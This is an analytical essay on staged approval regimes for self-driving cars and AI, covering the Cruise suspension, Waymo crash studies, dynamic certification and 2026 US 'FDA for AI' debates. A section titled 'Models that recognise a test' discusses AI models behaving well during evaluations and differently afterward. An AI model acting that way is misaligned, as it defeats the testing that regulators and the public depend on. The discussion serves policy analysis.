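Of the US states, California comes closest to staged approval. Since 2018 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has issued one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment to the public. To get the deployment permit, a company must declare the car's operational design domain and certify that the car cannot drive itself outside it. The company needs new approval to widen the domain. A second agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides which companies may carry passengers.

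The order of the permits matches London and Danks's progression from supervised to independent driving. But the evidence is weaker than they wanted, because the DMV relies mainly on the company's own tests and certifications.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, held all three permits. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but struck her. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is the right response to most collisions, but not when a person is under the car, and the software had not recognised that context.

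The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October, effective immediately. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver, so the suspension in effect returned it to the first stage. One of the DMV's grounds was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said that Cruise's first account omitted the dragging and that the department learned of it from another agency, which Cruise disputed.

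Withdrawal worked fairly well in this case. California took the cars off its roads 22 days after the crash, without waiting for a court or a recall. But its order had no force in Texas or Arizona, where Cruise stopped driverless service voluntarily. The case also supports London and Danks's emphasis on requiring companies to provide data, since a regulator that depends on the company's account has to wait for the company to disclose what happened. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

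Staging did not prevent the injury, and it is hard to see how it could have. A tester would have had to imagine another car throwing a pedestrian under the self-driving one. A staged system can still limit how many cars are on the road when such a case occurs. The DMV had tried this in August 2023, when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine.

The Teamsters union sued California's DMV in August 2026 over new regulations, as *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026) reports. A federal standard could displace state rules on the same aspects of driving. NHTSA says it wants one national standard to replace the patchwork of state rules, though the Transportation Department's September 2026 strategy leaves licensing and traffic enforcement to the states, according to Fischer's *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (2026).

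### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, allows the transport secretary to authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally, without a human monitoring it, in the locations and circumstances intended for self-driving. A company must take legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The government can demand information from that company, and withholding or falsifying safety information can be a crime. The government must also monitor how authorised vehicles perform in use, and it can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

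The Act also specifies which drivers self-driving cars should be compared with, which London and Danks left open. Its safety principles must aim for cars that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher bar than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

The 2018 proposal prescribes a sequence of stages, but the main scheme lets a company choose whether to seek permission for a narrow setting before a wider one. Much depends on detailed regulations, and the government plans full implementation in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 ministers brought forward small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme in the same Act. As written, the British law is the closest match to the proposal, but its main scheme has not yet been tested in practice.

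### How many miles are enough

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how much driving it would take to show that a car is no deadlier than a human driver. Suppose deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is then e^(−rn). For 95 percent confidence, n has to be large enough that a car as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of such a clean record:

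n = −ln(0.05) / r

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. Dividing 2.996 by that rate gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Average human drivers would have a 98 percent chance of causing no deaths over the two million miles that London and Danks called uninformative.

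Police-reported crashes are more common than deaths, so they show much sooner whether a robotaxi fleet is safer than human drivers. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have about four such crashes per million miles. Over 50 million miles, they would be expected to have about 200 crashes but only about half a death. If a robotaxi fleet had 60 crashes over that distance, chance would be a very poor explanation for the difference. A record of no deaths would be almost no evidence of greater safety, because an average human fleet would probably have none either.

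The quicker answer depends on assuming that a car with fewer crashes also has fewer deaths. That's plausible, but the Cruise case shows how an unusual mistake can make a survivable collision worse.

### Waymo's crash record

In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* comparing the company's driverless cars with human drivers. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and sorts crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Per mile, the driverless cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes of that type than human drivers, and 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries across all types.

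According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the paper extended an earlier one on 7.1 million miles, which matched Waymo's crashes to police records and adjusted for vehicle type, road type and underreporting. Part of the adjustment relies on estimates of unrecorded crashes, and the researchers work for Waymo.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, ran an independent check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal crash reports one by one and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22 percent of the crashes clearly or possibly qualified. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that, on that basis, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million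 miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often. Other drivers ran into the back of them 40 percent less often, which is evidence against the suspicion that robotaxis avoid crashes by braking erratically and endangering other drivers.

Waymo's safety advantage varied a good deal by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives crash reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. This supports approving a vehicle context by context, since a good average can hide a much smaller advantage in one city.

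By Waymo's own count, its cars had driven 271 million miles by September 2026, with 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had (Loupia 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). The distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's threshold, but it doesn't settle how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding car hit an empty, stationary Waymo and other vehicles. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, and Waymo changed its software many times over those miles.

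The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers is now strong, and the company got there without FDA-style approval. This counts against any claim that a car needs such approval to be safe. It also strengthens the objection about delay, which relies on Bailey's assumption that the new cars are safer. That assumption now has good support for one company. If a regulator had delayed Waymo for several years, more people would probably have been hurt.

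This does not show that approval was unnecessary in general. Cruise operated under the same federal rules and California permits as Waymo, and Uber was under the same federal rules when its test car killed Elaine Herzberg. Waymo also voluntarily did much of what London and Danks wanted to require. It began with safety drivers, removed them in one area at a time and expanded from there. The record therefore shows that a careful company can make staged testing work without a federal agency overseeing it, but it offers little evidence about how to stop a careless company before somebody gets hurt.

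London and Danks also complained that the public had no assurance of safety, and this remained true for years. Outsiders could check Waymo's record only after its cars had driven tens of millions of miles on public roads, and only because NHTSA had ordered companies to report crashes. The order does not require them to report mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues used mileage supplied by Waymo, while *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, which covers every company that files reports, could compare the types of crashes but not how often they happen.

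## From cars to AI in general, 2022 to 2026

After the 2018 paper, Danks worked with three engineers at the University of Texas at Austin on a version of the scheme for autonomous systems in general. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) propose that a regulator approve pairs of a use and a context, and keep revising the list as it learns from testing and deployment. Delivering parcels by drone over a suburb and over a city centre would be two separate pairs.

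Bakirtzis and colleagues keep the three stages of testing and their names, and take their description of a system from Kimmelman and London's work on drugs. The description covers the system's modules, the contexts in which it should work, the behaviour that counts as success in each context, and the variations in the environment it should withstand. This is close to the 2018 ensemble, although they cite neither the 2018 paper nor the 2017 article.

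The main addition is a formal mathematical model of the system, which designers write before they build the system and correct at every later stage. The confirmatory stage also gains a second purpose, to find systems that work exactly as designed but whose criteria for success differ from their users'. For example, a drone might deliver every parcel on time but wake the whole street at five in the morning.

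### The drone example

Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate the method with a drone that delivers parcels in an area where a ground robot also makes deliveries. The drone may fly only while it has a wireless connection. If it loses the connection, it must land where it is, and an incident occurs if it ends up in the same place as the robot. The drone's designer doesn't control the robot, so the robot moves at random in the model.

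The model treats the streets as a grid and the flight as a Markov decision process, in which the drone picks a move at each step and chance settles the outcome. Two of the chances are unknown. A flying drone loses its connection with probability p1 at each step, and a grounded one regains it with probability p2. The requirement is:

φ = ¬Crash U Goal

The U stands for "until". The drone must not crash until it has reached its goal, and it must reach the goal eventually. For given values of p1 and p2, the program Storm finds the way of flying most likely to meet the requirement and calculates how likely that is.

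At first the designer knows little about either probability, and might assume that both depend on signal strength and are therefore equal. On that assumption, the drone succeeds in at least about 93 percent of cases.

Assuming that p1 and p2 are equal is odd, because it means that a drone that often loses its connection also regains it quickly. In a city full of concrete, a weak signal would more plausibly cause frequent losses and slow recoveries. A grounded drone waits 1/p2 steps on average, which is about seven steps when p2 is 0.15 but fifty when p2 is 0.02, so the robot has much longer to run into the drone. The 93 percent figure leaves out frequent losses with slow recoveries, the combination that matters most. Bakirtzis and colleagues present the assumption only as a first guess. If tests show that the two probabilities differ, the designer returns to the early phase and works out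 the chance of success for each combination.

The resulting rule might allow the drone to fly only where p1 is between 0 and 0.15. A suburb might meet this condition even if the city does not. The company could then fit a more reliable radio or arrange for more signal towers. If the city has suitable rooftops, the company could also have the drone land on them, since the robot can't reach them. The drone would cross between roofs only when it was safe, and would succeed whatever the values of p1 and p2. It might have to wait a long time for the robot to move away from the goal, so the designer would need to add battery charge to the model.

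In this example, the context is represented by a number that an engineer can measure before the first delivery. A limit on that number is effectively a performance standard, though one the regulator expects to revise. The model may also provide a way to handle updates, which the 2018 scheme lacked. If a company changed only the radio, it could measure p1 again and keep most of its other evidence.

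But this example is much easier than the roadworks that concerned Danks and London, because the designer already knows that the danger is a collision with a robot. No limit on p1 would protect a child who picks up the grounded drone, because the model doesn't include children. Bakirtzis and colleagues accept that a formal guarantee can rest on wrong assumptions, and they rely on testing in deliberately difficult settings to expose them. The 93 percent figure is only an illustration, since no delivery company could accept a failure in every fourteen trips.

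### Embodied AI

*Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024), which Danks also co-wrote, directly cites the 2017 article as its first reference. It extends dynamic certification to embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical machine. A regulator might first allow a drone to fly over countryside by day, then add towns or night flights as it proved reliable, and withdraw permissions if its performance got worse.

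They call "deploy and monitor" a recipe for repeated failures. That is a fair description of how the federal government has treated most robotaxis.

Bakirtzis and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme still needs simulators with more realistic pedestrians and better ways for engineers to check that a formal model matches the machine. The scheme also assumes that officials can recognise good behaviour, and it "depends on standards tailored for AI systems". Danks was therefore still asking for standards seven years after *Beyond Standards*, which supports the milder reading of that title.

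### Why approval works for drugs

Calls for an "FDA for AI" have a separate origin. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* dates from 2016, before Danks and London's 2017 article, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, recommended an FDA-like regime to the US Senate in 2023. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) cites Tutt and Marcus but not Danks or London. Its argument parallels Danks and London's but examines the comparison with drugs more closely.

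Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, identify the core of the FDA's system as approval regulation, in which the regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The tests and the veto reinforce each other. A company that can't sell without approval has to run its trials the way the agency wants, and it tests more than it would by choice because the agency's standard is higher than its own. Since drug companies earn most from their newest products, even a successful company needs the agency's good opinion for its next application.

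Many rules have only one of these elements. For instance, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report certain test results for powerful models but did not make release depend on them.

The combination works for drugs under conditions that took decades to develop. A molecule is stable, so the agency can register it. The agency knows which companies are developing new ones, and there are few enough to track. It also knows where to look for harm. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have developed ways to measure liver damage and estimate how often it will occur. Trials are hard to hide because hospitals, funders and outside statisticians take part in them, and unapproved drugs are hard to sell because insurers won't pay for them.

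### Why frontier AI fits badly

A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, has no such stable form. A developer can fine-tune it (train it further on new data) or build it into software that gives it new abilities. Carpenter and Ezell point out that nobody has settled when the result counts as a new product. It is also unclear whether an incident with one version is informative about another. The company that deploys a model may not be the one that trained it, and may lack the information needed to test it.

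Release also shouldn't be the only point at which a model needs approval. A drug shelved after failing in trials is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a thief could steal a model that its developer had decided not to release. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether some models would need approval before training. Regulators could probably detect a large training run because it takes so much computing power, but not if it took place in a country that didn't cooperate.

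They consider the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk the most serious difficulty. Experts can attack a model to find its weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming, but they mostly look for failures that someone has already imagined. Similarly, the stress tests that banks went through before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Danks and London had the same worry about unforeseen traffic situations, but the problem is worse for AI in general because cars are at least limited to situations that arise on roads.

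Enforcement would be hard even with good tests. The FDA is an experienced agency that can veto companies' future products, yet five years after it approved the new drugs of 2008, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. The federal drug law of 1906 let the government act only after a drug was on sale. The government began requiring review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Regulators could similarly learn what to measure from lighter rules for AI, such as incident reporting. Carpenter and Ezell concede that under this gradual approach, the first severe failure might be hard to recover from.

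### Models that recognise a test

Carpenter and Ezell also warned that training might lead advanced models to behave well in tests and differently afterwards. Unlike a molecule, a model could do this by responding to some difference between a test and ordinary use.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not act on the suspicion. If it suspected a test just as often during ordinary work, the suspicion would give it no reason to behave worse there. A regulator would therefore need to compare how often the model suspects a test in each setting, and find out whether its behaviour changes when it does. Without that information, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

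NHTSA could move the dummy pedestrians in a test to keep carmakers from gaming it. Varying the test helps less with an AI model that can recognise even an unfamiliar test. Monitoring real use, as in London and Danks's confirmatory stage, avoids this problem because the situations are real. But monitoring reveals a failure only after it has happened, which is too late if the model has helped someone with a biological weapon, though acceptable if it has written a bad email.

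### Can the ensemble replace the molecule?

London and Danks's unit of approval was an ensemble, meaning a product together with the conditions of its use. For AI, this would be a model together with its safeguards, the tools it can use and the tasks it may perform. A fine-tuned version would be a new ensemble and so would need at least some new evidence. In principle, this definition handles modification after release reasonably well.

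Staged approval works only if the limits actually restrict how a system is used. A frontier model is useful because people can ask it to do almost anything, so the part of the ensemble that specifies permitted contexts would be nearly empty. The model would resemble a car meant to go anywhere, for which Danks and London thought advance testing least adequate. If a developer publishes the model's parameters, users can also remove the safeguards, and nothing confines the model to approved uses the way software confines a robotaxi to its approved area. The ensemble also doesn't cover theft or misuse before release. Staged approval suits specific products built on a model much better than the model itself.

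### The American dispute of 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which were "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorises a mandatory licence. Major developers had already agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluate models for national security risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

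The administration soon blocked a release by other means. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, when Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the ban too complex to enforce and shut the models down. Fable returned weeks later with new restrictions. OpenAI also delayed a model after a reported request from the White House.

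On 3 July, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's departing AI adviser, told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI". He said a central agency would put "sand in the gears" of progress, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

Cato agrees that FDA-style approval is a bad model for AI, but considers the improvised alternative, which it calls "a licensing system in disguise", worse in some ways. No public standard defined a dangerous model, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the controls lifted. An agency created by Congress would at least have to give reasons and hear appeals. This complaint about procedure is stronger than Cato's prediction that companies refusing the voluntary tests will face retaliation, which goes beyond the evidence of these two cases.

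In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, the government had separated the two elements of approval regulation. The executive order provided for tests that could not block a release, and the export controls blocked a release without a published test. London and Danks wanted a regulator that could withdraw a product, but they wanted it to set its benchmarks in advance and with public involvement.

By late July the administration was reportedly close to a final framework. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, lists the remaining questions, including what counted as a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested a third possibility, that the industry and the administration might agree on a body like FINRA, through which American brokerage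 firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Such a body would have expertise from the start, but the worry about capture would apply to it even more than to London and Danks's agency.

California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They resemble NHTSA's crash-reporting requirements more than drug approval.

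Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped to create modern AI, called on a podcast in October for FDA-style approval, which would require companies to convince a regulator that a model is safe before they release it. He compared this with drug approval and put the cost of satisfying the FDA at about a billion dollars for a drug, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). The American Action Forum had used a similar figure to argue against approval for cars, but Hinton thinks AI should have to meet at least this kind of requirement. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) reports that the idea had come up at a closed briefing for US senators that Hinton attended.

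Putting the burden of proof on the company works for drugs because companies and the FDA broadly agree on what counts as proof, but there is no such agreement for frontier models. A regulator that demanded real proof of safety might have to refuse every model, while one that accepted the existing tests could approve a model that passed only because it recognised them. Hinton also guesses that the situation will become much worse within a year or two, whereas American drug regulation took 56 years to go from the 1906 law to requiring proof of effectiveness.

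### Staged permission in medicine

Staged approval is easier to apply to medical AI with a narrow job. A British commission has proposed provisional authorisation for such systems, called an "L-plate" after the sign learner drivers display. Danks and London made a similar comparison, beginning their argument with the lack of a driving test for software.

Suppose an AI system could prescribe acne treatments from a short list of creams. A regulator might require a physician to approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they were made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

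Such a scheme would cover one system, one condition and a short list of drugs, which gives regulators a clear unit to approve that a frontier model lacks. It would also loosen supervision step by step, as London and Danks proposed. But the samples would be small. If physicians found no dangerous prescription among the first 100 patients, the calculation that Kalra and Paddock applied to miles would give 95 percent confidence only that the true rate was below about 3 percent. After 500 patients without one, the limit would be about 0.6 percent. That may be low enough for acne creams but would be too high for drugs that can kill. The first 100 patients may also include few difficult cases, such as rashes that only look like acne. London and Danks would have had testers seek out such cases.
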